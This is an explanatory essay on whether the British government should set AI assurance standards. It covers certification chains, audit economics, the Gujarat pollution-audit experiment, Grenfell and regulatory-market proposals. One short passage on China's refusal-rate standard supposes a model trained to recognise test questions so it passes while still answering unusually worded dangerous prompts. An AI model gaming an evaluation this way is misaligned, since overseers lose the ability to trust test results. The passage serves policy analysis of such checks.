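# Should government set AI assurance standards? The British approach and its alternatives

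## What AI assurance is, and what it means for a government to set its standards

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. This definition comes from *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran British AI policy from 2023 until July 2026. The term began in accounting and spread to cyber security and quality management. In AI, it covers anything from a software team's tests of its own product to a formal inspection by an outside firm.

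AI assurance is needed because most people who rely on an AI system cannot inspect it. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government advisory body, compares this to buying a supermarket ready meal. The shopper never visits the factory and the supermarket never visits most of the farms, so both rely on food safety standards and on people further up the supply chain who have checked that producers meet them.

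A standard is a published document that sets out what a product, process or organisation must do, or how to test it. Without a common standard, two auditors can measure different things and both report success. DSIT's guide states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Governments disagree about who should write standards and whether anyone should have to follow them. Britain has mostly encouraged private bodies to write them, while the European Union has put requirements into law.

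### One system, several kinds of check

In an invented example, a council wants software to rank the households on its waiting list for social housing. A vendor has trained a system on ten years of past allocations. The system reads each application and gives it a priority score, and housing officers offer homes to the highest-scoring households first.

Before signing, the council would probably start with a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For example, applicants' medical letters might leak, or the software may have learned from past officers' decisions to treat some groups unfairly. An impact assessment is similar but looks at wider effects, such as those on equality and human rights. Both depend heavily on judgement and suit questions that nobody can yet answer with a measurement.

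A bias audit is more like an experiment. CDEI traced one version to discrimination research in which investigators submit two equally good CVs, one with a white British-sounding name and the other with a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the responses. The council's auditor could do the same with pairs of housing applications. This would detect a system that is influenced by names but miss one that is influenced by postcodes that correlate with ethnicity, so the auditor would also want to examine the training data and real applicants' scores.

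Performance testing measures how well the software does its job. The council might take a thousand past applications that were never fed into the system, ask experienced officers to rank them under the council's allocation policy, and count how often their rankings differ from the system's. Someone has to decide before the test how many differences are acceptable.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology showed in its guide how several kinds of standard can support a single bias audit. Some define terms such as "bias" and "fairness", some give methods of measurement, and some describe how a company should organise its work. Others set thresholds, and these become contentious because they depend on a question the department asks in the guide: "Is some bias acceptable?" A statistician can measure the gap between two groups' scores, but how large a gap to tolerate is a judgement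 about fairness. Whoever writes a threshold into a standard makes that judgement for everyone who uses it, which is much of the reason it matters whether a company, a committee or a government writes the standard.

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person meets a standard. Buyers can easily confuse these types of certification. For example, the vendor might show the council a genuine certificate that covers how the vendor runs its business but not whether the ranking software works.

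### Who does the checking

Auditors classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, or self-assessment, the vendor tests its own software. The vendor can see all the code and training data, but it has an interest in favourable results. In a second-party check, the council tests the software as a customer. The council has good reason to be careful because it must answer to the applicants, but the vendor may refuse to hand over its data, and few councils employ people who could interpret it.

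A third-party check comes from a body independent of both. This is often the best option, but according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), outside assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need because their clients worry about commercial secrets. Some assurers see the inner workings of a system, while others see only documents. If the vendor pays for the check, the checker also has a reason to keep the vendor happy, and so may be less independent than it looks.

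Someone has to take responsibility for the result, whoever does the checking. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) described a standoff between developers, who say they only make a tool that buyers must use properly, and buyers, who say developers must make the tool work. In the housing case, the vendor would say the score was only advice, and the council would reply that it had bought the advice in good faith. CDEI thought both might be responsible, and that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle the question.

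### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the vendor offers the council a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Several things have to happen before the council has grounds to believe the certificate.

1. The vendor sets up an "AI management system", meaning a set of policies, objectives and processes for its AI work. It assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself at planned intervals and corrects what it finds wrong.
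2. A certification body sends auditors to the vendor. If they find that the vendor meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the body issues the certificate. It returns for surveillance audits, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.
3. An accreditation body examines the certification body. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation is official confirmation that a certification, testing or inspection body is competent and impartial, and officials like to describe it as "checking the checkers".

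UKAS uses two standards as its criteria for the last step. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all kinds of management systems, and the newer ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published, applies to certifiers of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 contains rules on what auditors must know about AI, on conflicts of interest and on how long an audit should take. The rule on time matters because certifiers compete for clients and shorter audits are cheaper.

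Accreditation also attaches to a specific activity. A certifier with UKAS accreditation for information security cannot carry it over to AI.

Within Britain, UKAS is "the last level of control in the conformity assessment chain", according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* guidance. "Conformity assessment" is the general term for testing, inspection and certification. The government still monitors UKAS, and accreditation bodies from other European countries evaluate it periodically.

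A certifier can also skip the last step, because accreditation is voluntary. The same guidance records concern among British certification bodies about the growing number of organisations that sell certificates without it. A certifier that falsely implies it is accredited may be committing an offence, but one that doesn't mention accreditation is apparently within the law. The council therefore has to check for the UKAS symbol itself.

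### What the certificate leaves out

Even with every link in place, the council would know little about the software it is buying. ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage risks and opportunities across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

The text bears this out. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical Indian edition, leaves four important choices to the company:

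- It determines the scope of its own management system, so a certificate might cover one part of the vendor's business and not the team that makes the housing software.
- It sets its own objectives for AI.
- It sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
- It selects its own controls. An annex lists reference controls on matters such as data quality and event logs, but the company can leave some out if it documents a justification.

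Testing works the same way. One listed control is that the company define measures for verifying its AI systems and specify criteria for their use. An auditor can therefore confirm that the vendor has a testing procedure and follows it, but this does not establish that the software ranks disabled applicants fairly. A vendor could hold a valid certificate while selling a system that fails the council's bias audit.

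The certificate still has some value. A certified vendor should have a named person in charge, a way for staff to report concerns, and records that the council can ask to see. These make it easier to check the software properly, and a vendor without them is probably a riskier choice. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows such a certificate to form part of a wider scheme that certifies AI products. But the council would still have to test the ranking software or find someone else who had tested it.

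### BSI, NPL and UKAS

Three national bodies are responsible for standards, measurement and accreditation in Britain. Officials call them the "quality infrastructure", and each has a different relationship with the state.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body, which publishes British Standards and represents the country in ISO and the IEC. It operates under a Royal Charter and does not distribute profits to shareholders, but Sims notes in *BSI and UK Government agree on updated Memorandum of Understanding* that its status as national standards body has no statutory backing. That status rests on BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the government, which is not legally binding. Under the memorandum, the government pays an annual grant towards standards work that the market would not support, and promises to respect BSI's independence. The government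 still has a say in drafting, because its officials sit on BSI's technical committees. Before a draft British Standard goes out for public consultation, they indicate whether the government is likely to accept it for regulation or purchasing.

BSI both helps write standards and sells certification. It contributes to ISO/IEC 42001 as the British member of ISO, and BSI (2025) announced that November that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited to audit companies against the standard. The memorandum addresses this dual role with a "ring fence", under which BSI must spend the government's money only on standards work, must not run that work to favour its commercial side, and must not let British Standards discriminate between certifiers. Commercial profits may still fund standards work, and if the standards side makes a loss, BSI will normally cover it with profits from its other businesses,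 including certification. This keeps standards work going at little public expense, but it also gives the national standards body a financial interest in a healthy market for certificates.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the national measurement institute, and the closest of the three to the state. NPL's *General Terms and Conditions of Purchase* describe it as a company wholly owned by DSIT. NPL works on the science of measurement, which assurance needs because an accuracy figure means little unless another laboratory could repeat the test and get about the same result.

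UKAS is an independent not-for-profit body, but unlike BSI, it has a legal basis for its position. The government appointed it the sole national accreditation body under 2009 regulations. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with UKAS, ministers set its priorities each year, and its income comes mainly from fees it charges the bodies it accredits. The government can also help pay to set up a new accreditation service where government policy needs one.

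The department that sponsors UKAS and deals with BSI became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July 2026. In the same reshuffle the government broke up DSIT and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet sets out. So the officials who decide on AI strategy and those who oversee accreditation still work in different departments.

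### Five degrees of state involvement

To say that a government "sets the standards" for AI assurance could mean several things. They run roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Convening. The government brings companies, regulators and standards bodies together and leaves the result to them. It supports the AI Standards Hub, for instance, in which BSI, NPL and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) help British organisations take part in writing international standards.
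2. Funding. The government pays for assurance work that nobody else would pay for. In 2024 DSIT ran a competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, that gave over £500,000 to four teams for new ways to audit AI systems for bias.
3. Endorsing a private standard. The government recommends a document that somebody else wrote. DSIT's guide, for example, offers ISO/IEC 42001 as the yardstick for an organisation that wants to demonstrate good internal governance of AI.
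4. Writing a standard. Officials draft the text themselves or direct the drafting, and so decide what counts as good enough. Companies may remain free to ignore it.
5. Requiring compliance by law. A company that does not comply faces a penalty, or cannot sell its product at all.

The order is only rough, because the body that writes a standard may not be the one that enforces it. The European Union's AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", which private bodies write and companies can use to show that they meet the law. A British ministry, by contrast, can write a standard itself and leave it voluntary.

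Public purchasing can also make a voluntary standard a requirement for vendors who want public contracts, without any new law. The government already recommends that local authorities which need third-party checks get them from UKAS-accredited bodies. The housing council would create such a requirement if it went further and accepted bids only from vendors with an accredited certificate.

Since a single label such as "voluntary" or "state-led" hides so much, it is more useful to put the same five questions to every scheme:

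- Who writes the standard?
- Who checks against it?
- Who checks the checkers?
- Who pays?
- What happens to those who ignore it?

An international committee writes ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI represents the United Kingdom on it. In Britain, certification bodies check vendors against the standard, and UKAS assesses the certification bodies that apply for accreditation. Vendors pay the certification bodies, which pay UKAS for accreditation. A council that wants to read the standard pays ISO 225 Swiss francs for a copy. A vendor that ignores the standard breaks no British law, but at worst it may lose a customer that wanted to see a certificate.

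## The arguments for and against a state role

The council in the housing example can ask its vendor for a certificate, but the vendor can refuse. Supporters of a larger state role think this leaves buyers with weak audits and gives no say to the people the software ranks. Opponents often agree that the market works badly but doubt that officials would do better. Some of the dispute is about values, but a surprising amount is about the practical question of whether a second person can repeat an auditor's check and get the same answer.

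### Why careful auditors might leave the market

Suppose a careful audit of the ranking software costs the auditor £50,000 and is worth £60,000 to the council, because it would catch serious faults early. A superficial audit costs £10,000 and is worth £12,000. (These figures are invented.) Both produce a report with charts and firm conclusions, so the council cannot tell which it has bought.

If half of all auditors are careful, an audit picked at random is worth £36,000 on average, and a sensible buyer will pay no more than that. A careful auditor would lose £14,000 on every job at that price, so careful auditors leave or start to cut corners. Buyers come to expect only superficial work and will pay at most £12,000 for it. Economists call this adverse selection. The council and a careful auditor would both have happily agreed to a careful audit for £55,000, but neither can convince the other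 of that.

A quality mark could keep careful auditors in the market if few superficial ones also get it. A body would inspect auditors and give the mark to those who pass, which we assume includes every careful auditor. If 30% of superficial auditors also pass, there are 30 of them for every 100 careful auditors with the mark, and a marked audit is worth an average of (100 × £60,000 + 30 × £12,000) ÷ 130, or about £48,900. That is still less than a careful audit costs. If only 20% of superficial auditors pass, the average rises to £52,000 and careful auditors stay.

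| Superficial auditors who obtain the mark | Average worth of a marked audit | Do careful auditors stay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £60,000 | Yes |
| 10% | £55,600 | Yes |
| 20% | £52,000 | Yes |
| 30% | £48,900 | No |
| 100% | £36,000 | No |

The tipping point is just over 26%. So a fairly good mark can fail completely, and a slightly better one can work.

Even the better mark could easily fail. At 20%, a careful auditor earns at most £2,000 per job, and would leave if the mark cost more than that per audit in fees and paperwork. A superficial auditor with the same mark earns up to £42,000, which is a strong reason to cheat the inspection and will probably attract more superficial auditors to the business. If they outnumbered careful auditors by two to one, the inspector could pass only about 13% of them before careful auditors left.

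The same arithmetic would hold if a private body issued the mark instead of the state, provided it turned away the right auditors. Buyers can also judge an auditor without a mark by asking its past customers, hiring an expert to read the report, or relying on an insurer that refuses to cover badly audited systems. But these methods work best when a bad audit is discovered quickly, and a fault in the housing software might stay hidden for years because rejected housing applicants never see anyone else's score. A private issuer that charges auditors for its mark also earns more by passing more of them.

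The argument therefore supports a strict mark, with the issuer overseen by a body that does not gain from leniency. The government could fill that role. UKAS already does a version of it, although most of its income comes from fees paid by the bodies it assesses.

### When the audited firm picks its auditor

The argument so far assumes that the buyer of an audit wants it to be careful, but a vendor that pays for an audit of its own product may want a superficial or at least favourable one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal for the most advanced AI models. Outside evaluators mostly get access when the developer invites or hires them, and the developer then largely decides what they test, how long they have and what they may publish.

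The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their licence for false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

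All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules, which changed four things.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
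3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of readings and measured the same pollutants at the same spots.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closer to these repeat measurements earned more.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat measurements at plants still under the old rules, to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass without looking too good.

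Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the result is hard to attribute to better auditors joining the scheme.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern reflects how the regulator punished plants. It saved its harshest penalties for those far over the limit, so they had the most to fear from more honest audits.

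The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which of them caused the results. Weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped, because reported pollution under the new rules jumped when that pay began. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre that all four economists belong to. Plants now pay a fixed price for the audit.

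A defender of private assurance could fairly point out that the auditors stayed private throughout. But a purely voluntary market would struggle to copy the reform, since a plant that disliked its assigned auditor could decline to be audited. The results also suggest that licensing is not enough, because Gujarat's auditors made up readings even though they were licensed, had limited workloads and could be struck off.

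How far this carries over to AI depends on the third change. The engineers usually arrived within a couple of weeks and used the same equipment, so a large disagreement meant somebody had made a mistake. An AI vendor may update the software between checks, and two competent testers may disagree about what to measure. Repeat checks would work well for counts, such as how often the housing software departs from the council's policy on a fixed set of applications. I expect they would help far less with a judgement such as "this company manages its risks adequately", because there is no second reading to compare with the first.

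### Grenfell Tower and the people who check the checkers

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Combustible cladding panels installed in a recent refurbishment were the main reason the flames spread so fast. The panels had certificates, and the public inquiry's final report in September 2024 examined how they were granted.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* describes how the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, had certified the cladding panel and one brand of insulation. Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, had certified the same insulation and another brand, so not all the certificates came from private business. The Inquiry found that by the time of the refurbishment such certificates "had become a powerful marketing tool".

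UKAS accredited the BBA, just as it now accredits certifiers of AI management systems. The Inquiry judged UKAS "too lenient" with the BBA, according to BMTA's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024), a summary from a trade body for testing laboratories. UKAS also failed to follow its own policy of watching the Building Research Establishment, a fire-testing laboratory, carry out a live test every four years. It relied heavily on the bodies it accredited to find and report their own weaknesses, and its assessments were still flawed after the fire.

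The Inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue the certificates itself. The government accepted this only "in principle" and then declined the central part. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) says that a regulator that tested and certified products would have "a new conflict of interest". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator* explains that one body would both test products and judge whether the testing was good enough.

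This worry is reasonable, because if a product the regulator had certified caught fire, the regulator would have to investigate itself. But it could also be an argument for two public bodies, one to certify and the other to supervise. Keeping private certifiers leaves the older conflict of interest in place, because their income comes from the manufacturers they judge.

The government has responded by proposing more state supervision of the private certifiers. They would need a licence from the national regulator and would have to follow a statutory code. UKAS would have a stronger oversight role, and the regulator would have powers over the whole process. In September 2026 the government was still considering responses to its consultation.

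Grenfell shows that each body in an assurance chain can trust the one below it without checking its work closely, so adding a government body helps only if its staff observe tests themselves. Grenfell does not show that UKAS is lenient with AI certifiers, whose work it has only recently begun to accredit.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Even buyers who can judge audits perfectly will buy too few of them if most of the harm from faults falls on someone else. Here, the rankings affect applicants, who are not party to the contract between the council and the vendor. Suppose a fault would cost the council £5,000 in complaints and cause applicants harm worth £100,000 through extra months in bad housing. A council that counted only its own losses would refuse to spend £10,000 on a check that was certain to prevent the fault.

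Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest. There is also a problem of fairness between companies. The blogger wildandempty notes in *Auditing AI Without Illusions* that without a mandate, firms that care about their reputation pay for audits while laggards free-ride.

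Opponents can answer that the courts can deal with this. If injured applicants could sue and win, the council would have to cover their £100,000 loss, so it would buy the audit without being required to. But applicants would first have to discover the fault, then prove that the software, and not a shortage of houses, had kept them waiting. Liability works much better when the failure is obvious, as in a car crash, than when it lies in a score nobody sees. It also comes too late for harms that no payment could compensate for. The argument for a state role therefore seems strong for systems that affect people who did not choose them and cannot inspect them, but it is weak for tools whose faults mostly inconvenience the buyer.

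But this does little to settle who should write the standard, which depends more on a claim about authority. Someone has to decide how large a gap between ethnic groups the council should tolerate in its housing scores. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that a democracy should not leave such choices to companies or engineers. They call the problem a "democratic deficit".

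Hadfield and Clark's example is a technical report on bias that ISO published in 2021, which lists sources of bias and statistical ways to measure it. They point out that elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, drawing on case law and with some accountability to the public. They think it is a mistake even to expect a committee of experts to reach consensus on this.

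Even if the law defines what is unlawful, whoever chooses how to measure an AI system makes part of the decision about whether it passes, because different measures can give different results. For example, the housing software might offer homes to two ethnic groups at equal rates but make twice as many mistakes about one of them. It would then pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

Government drafting is not automatically more democratic either, because an official can settle a threshold in an annex that no elected politician reads. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sensible division of labour, in which lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need an independent check, and the checkers apply them without deciding for themselves which risks deserve regulation. I doubt many people on either side would object to that, but they would disagree about how much of the technical detail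 lawmakers should set.

### Writing standards before the science settles

The most serious argument against state standards is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Methods for evaluating AI are still maturing, and Kalkar and colleagues describe large gaps in them. Most tests measure what a model can do with text, and few measure how people behave when they use it or how it affects the organisation around it. A government that wrote today's tests into law could oblige companies to keep running them after better ones appeared. It could also give the false impression that experts agree.

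Hadfield and Clark describe, for example, how China's standards body turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into exact requirements. A developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

An auditor could check these numbers in an afternoon. But a developer could train its model to recognise the kind of question the test uses, and a model that passed might still answer a dangerous question that was worded unusually. Hadfield and Clark note that the standard's effect on quality and cost is unknown.

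Supporters of state standards can point out that waiting is also a choice, since companies are already selling AI systems and private standards can entrench a poor method just as government ones can. Governments can also revise standards or give them an expiry date. Perhaps most usefully, they can start with requirements that do not depend on settled science. For example, they could require vendors to record which version of their software an auditor tested, give the auditor access to it and publish the method. Such requirements would be worth having under almost any theory of measurement, so unsettled science is a much better reason to delay legal pass marks than to delay rules of this kind.

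### Expertise and licensed private regulators

A related objection is that officials lack the skill. Governments find it hard to match the salaries of AI companies, and by the time a ministry understands one kind of system, the industry may have moved to another. The difficulty is smaller where existing regulators lead, because a medicines regulator, for example, already understands medicine. Britain has also hired technical staff to test advanced models at its AI Security Institute. But Hadfield and Clark think recruitment is only part of the problem, because government engineers would also lack the money and incentives to invent new ways of supervising AI.

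*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) first set out the proposal for "regulatory markets", in which government would still have a role.

1. The government decides what result it wants. This might be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Private organisations develop methods to achieve that result and apply for a licence as regulators. One might audit training data, while another runs statistical tests on a system in use.
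3. The law requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose between several and switch.
4. The government measures the results. If a regulator's clients do badly, it can suspend or revoke the licence.

The regulators compete on cost and convenience, but they are all supposed to provide the level of public protection set by the licence. The state sets the goals, and private firms have a commercial reason to find better methods. An American proposal for a body modelled on financial self-regulation would rely less on competition.

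Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that there may be too few AI companies of a given type to support several regulators, and that regulators may collude or quietly help their clients cheat. They also give two historical warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported.

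In the scheme's favour, a government might need to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. But Hadfield and Clark accept that their model cannot create the political will to regulate.

The Gujarat experiment points to a further problem with regulatory markets. A company picks its regulator, much as Gujarat's plants picked their auditors, and can switch if it dislikes strict treatment. Only the government's ability to spot bad results and withdraw a licence prevents a race to the bottom. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw licences, but that did not keep auditors honest until someone began to repeat their measurements.

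This is manageable for car accidents, because governments can count crashes, but much harder for rare disasters. Hadfield and Clark's worked example is the risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can wait and compare how many attacks each regulator's clients enabled, so Hadfield and Clark would have a panel of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that the model is safe. The government would then need, on that panel, much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to find elsewhere. It would still need fewer experts than if it did all the testing itself, which may be the scheme's main advantage in this area.

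### Capture and the cost to small firms

Large companies have the staff to sit on committees, answer consultations and supply the data that officials lack. They may use this access to shape a standard in their favour, which economists call regulatory capture. A company might push for a test that its product already passes, or for paperwork that a smaller rival cannot afford.

Capture by industry is a real danger when government sets standards, but private standard-setting carries the same risk. Hadfield and Clark cite research by the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe on the private body that sets American accounting standards. Industry groups supplied 60 to 65% of the responses to that body's draft proposals. Kalkar and colleagues worry about capture in a regime with almost no state role, where evaluators work inside AI companies on terms the companies set.

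State involvement makes capture matter more, though. Buyers can ignore a voluntary standard dominated by a few large companies and use another, but everybody has to follow a legal one. Capture is therefore mainly an objection to compulsory standards, and a reason to pay for consumer groups, academics and small firms to help draft them.

Compliance would also cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. The £50,000 audit would take 5% of the revenue of a company with sales of £1 million, but 0.005% for one with sales of £1 billion. The usual remedy is to exempt firms below a threshold. Gujarat exempted plants that discharged little waste water, and a 2026 Illinois law requires yearly audits only of "large frontier AI developers".

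A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI is, however. Three people could write the housing software and sell it to fifty councils. Kalkar and colleagues would base the requirements on how a model is used, so the same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants and none when it drafts emails. This spares most small firms, but the three-person housing firm would still have to pay the full cost of its audit. A government that wants the firm audited without putting it out of business might have to pay part of that cost.

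### Badges that mislead and rules that differ

The quality-mark example assumed that buyers knew how often the mark was wrong, but real buyers may not. If 30% of superficial auditors hold the mark but buyers believe that none do, they will pay up to £60,000 for audits worth £48,900 on average. Careful auditors stay in business, but only because buyers are mistaken. A crown or a government logo could make this worse by leading people to trust the mark more than the inspections justify.

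Buyers can also misread what a badge covers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system, used for a stated purpose in a stated setting, and not to a company or brand in general. If the housing vendor updated its software, or sold it to a hospital to rank patients, the old finding would no longer apply.

The remedy is probably to put more information on the certificate. After the Grenfell fire, the Inquiry recommended that certificates include copies of all the test results that support them, and the government has said that people choosing a product should be able to see those results free of charge. The results will not help a busy council officer much, but they would let a journalist or a rival firm find weaknesses in the evidence. A public body can require this disclosure more easily than a private certifier can, because the certifier's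 clients may prefer a less demanding competitor.

Different rules in different places are a further cost. In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed them, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. It said that California would get its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, and that this could fragment the rules. The alliance's members would bear some of the costs, but the concern is not imaginary. Kalkar and colleagues list four American states that passed laws on independent AI checks in 2026, and no two took the same approach:

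- California will designate "independent verification organisations", meaning expert bodies that check AI systems, but does not require anyone to use one. AI auditors must also register with the state by 2029.
- Connecticut started a pilot with up to five such organisations, which assess systems against risk standards set by the state.
- Illinois requires the yearly audits mentioned above from 2028.
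- Virginia asked a commission whether such organisations would be feasible and useful.

Industry is divided on this. OpenAI supported both Californian laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A company that expects regulation anyway may well prefer a strict national law to milder laws that differ from state to state.

International standards are the obvious way to limit fragmentation, but they bring back the problem of who decides about values. Hadfield and Clark suggest that countries share private regulators instead of rules. In their example, seven such regulators test facial recognition software by three different methods. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts and sets its own targets for fairness between groups. A company could then hire one regulator licensed in several countries and sell in all of them. Nobody has tried this on any scale for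 AI, and companies would still have to meet different targets in different countries. For a medium-sized market such as Britain, fragmentation seems a strong argument against inventing a unique national test, but a much weaker one against requiring firms to meet an international test.

### What the public wants

If the public should have authority over acceptable risk, its opinions matter. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported, around the government reshuffle of September 2025, a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five British respondents supported a UK AI regulator. For powerful AI systems, 96% wanted audits and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe ones, while 90% wanted official approval before companies trained the most advanced models. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety.

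City AM did not print the questions or the sample size, so these figures should be read with some caution. Polls rarely find 96% of people in favour of anything. The percentage may have left out people who answered "don't know", or the question may have been hard to say no to, since hardly anyone will oppose an audit of a powerful system if no cost is mentioned.

Kalkar and colleagues report a 2026 Quinnipiac University survey in which 86% of American respondents favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if this slowed development. In another American survey, by Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, 56% would entrust the design of safeguards to "independent subject matter experts".

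These polls suggest that large majorities want someone other than the companies to check AI, and that many would give something up to get it. They are much less clear about whether the checks should be done by a civil servant or a licensed private auditor. Someone who wants "audits of powerful systems" could be happy with either, and might reasonably care more about whether the auditor is able to find problems.

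## 2021 to 2024: encouraging a market and letting regulators lead

In 2021 the British government set out to encourage an industry of private AI auditors, then small and disorganised. In 2023 it asked existing regulators to decide what counted as good AI in their fields. It did both without passing a new law, creating a new regulator or making audits compulsory.

### From a review of bias to a plan for an industry

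CDEI came to assurance through its work on discrimination. In November 2020 it published a review of bias in algorithms that make decisions about people, and called for industry standards and professional services to help organisations address that bias. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, wanted something similar. The government promised an assurance plan in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, and CDEI prepared for it by running pilot projects with partners, including researchers at University College London. This history comes from CDEI's press release for the plan, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*.

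CDEI published its plan, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, in December 2021, in a short version for decision-makers and a much longer one. CDEI wanted Britain to have a "thriving and effective" assurance industry within five years, or by December 2026.

Much of the appeal was economic. CDEI thought AI assurance could grow like the British cyber security industry, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time staff and was worth almost £4 billion a year. The government put the AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024. CDEI also hoped for influence abroad, because ISO's widely used standards for quality management and information security both grew out of British ones.

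In a CDEI survey, over a fifth of the organisations that planned to start using AI named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. CDEI cited this as a reason to build trust through assurance. But a firm that doesn't know who is liable when its AI goes wrong may need clearer law more than assurance.

### The six priorities

CDEI described six things that had to change.

1. Demand. Organisations mostly paid for checks on problems that could embarrass them. CDEI wanted buyers to understand all the risks they were accountable for and to ask suppliers for evidence about them.
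2. Supply. The market was fragmented and mainly served developers. CDEI wanted large and small firms to compete across the full range of checks.
3. Standards. Many committees were at work, but few of them were writing the kind of document an auditor could use.
4. A profession. Buyers had no accepted way to tell a competent AI auditor from an incompetent one.
5. Regulation. A few regulators had started to turn their concerns about AI into requirements that an auditor could check, and CDEI wanted the rest to do the same.
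6. Independent research. Outsiders had already found serious faults. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had uncovered racial and gender bias in AI services from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. CDEI wanted companies to give such researchers access and to consider paying them for the faults they found, as software companies do for security flaws.

On the demand side, CDEI saw a danger that companies choosing their own checks would choose flattering ones, which it called "ethics washing". It proposed defining clearly what companies should get checked and then holding them to it. But as an advisory body it could do neither itself, and the roadmap did not give the job to anyone in particular.

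CDEI wanted standards for how organisations manage AI, and for how to measure risk and performance, before anyone tried to set thresholds that AI systems must meet. It argued that people disagree about acceptable levels of risk, that the right level varies with the use, and that practices are easier to inspect than results. Early sustainability labels, for instance, certified farming methods because inspectors could check those more easily than environmental effects.

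CDEI hoped standards bodies would settle on a small number of ways to measure bias. Regulators, industry bodies or individual companies could then decide how much bias was acceptable in a given setting. Under this plan, the council in the housing example would get a common way to measure the gap between ethnic groups, but no standard limit on how large that gap could be.

CDEI also argued on safety grounds for examining management as well as test results. It wrote that most accidents involving software begin with flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and a performance test only shows whether software does what somebody specified. The housing software could pass every test of whether it follows the council's policy even if the policy was unfair.

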